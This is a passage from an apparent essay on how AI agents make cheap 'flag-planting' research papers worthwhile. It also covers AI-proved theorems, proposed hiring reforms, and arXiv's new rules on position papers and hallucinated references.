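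This is no longer only a joke, because AI agents can make vague papers worth an author's time. Suppose that such a paper has a one in 50 chance of covering an idea that later becomes important, and that the credit would be worth 50 days' work to its author. The expected benefit is one day's work. An author who needs two weeks to write the paper would lose time, but one whose agent drafts it in an afternoon would come out ahead and could do the same for the next 49 ideas. Raffel's coding agent was about that fast. This calculation leaves out the harm to the author's reputation, which may be small if nobody reads most of the papers.

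Flag-planting is less of a problem with theorems, even when AI systems can prove them cheaply, because whoever publishes a checked proof first has actually solved the problem, whereas a vague empirical paper may establish little except its date. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result in the October release cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems to solve 372, so the cost per solution, counting failures, was perhaps ten times higher. That is still very little for a problem people had spent years on.

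Employers could reduce the reward for posting many papers. In a November post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow shared a proposal from a group of theory professors that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and test how well the candidate understands them. Someone with 50 flag-planting papers could then show only three, though these could be the three that had proved successful.

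### arXiv's new rules

arXiv has dealt with some of the flood directly. On 31 October 2025, it announced that its computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them. Language models had made papers without new results quick to write, it explained, and hundreds of review articles were arriving every month.

This rule stops a researcher from claiming a whole subject with a quick survey or an essay on where the field should go. It does not affect a paper that presents a method and one thin experiment, which is what most people mean by flag-planting. The rule could also delay useful criticism. If someone criticized an overclaiming preprint in a position paper, as Goldberg might have done in 2017, the reply would have to wait for peer review while the preprint was already on arXiv.

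In 2026, arXiv introduced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain hallucinated references, which are citations of works that do not exist. Language models sometimes invent these, and leaving them in a paper is good evidence that no author read the draft carefully. Moderators don't need expertise in the subject to confirm that a cited work doesn't exist, as they would to identify an exaggerated claim. The penalty is severe in a fast-moving field because banned authors can't use arXiv to establish the date of their work.

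But an author can check a reference list in an hour without changing the paper's claims. Real citations that have little to do with the argument, like those Moshkovitz complained about, would also pass. Neither rule requires authors to justify the word "first" or to compare their method with a properly tuned baseline, and neither changes the date arXiv gives to a thin first version.

The rules also don't cover work that authors post elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI both released their VP ≠ VNP papers on GitHub, and 新智元 used the timestamps there to determine which proof came first.
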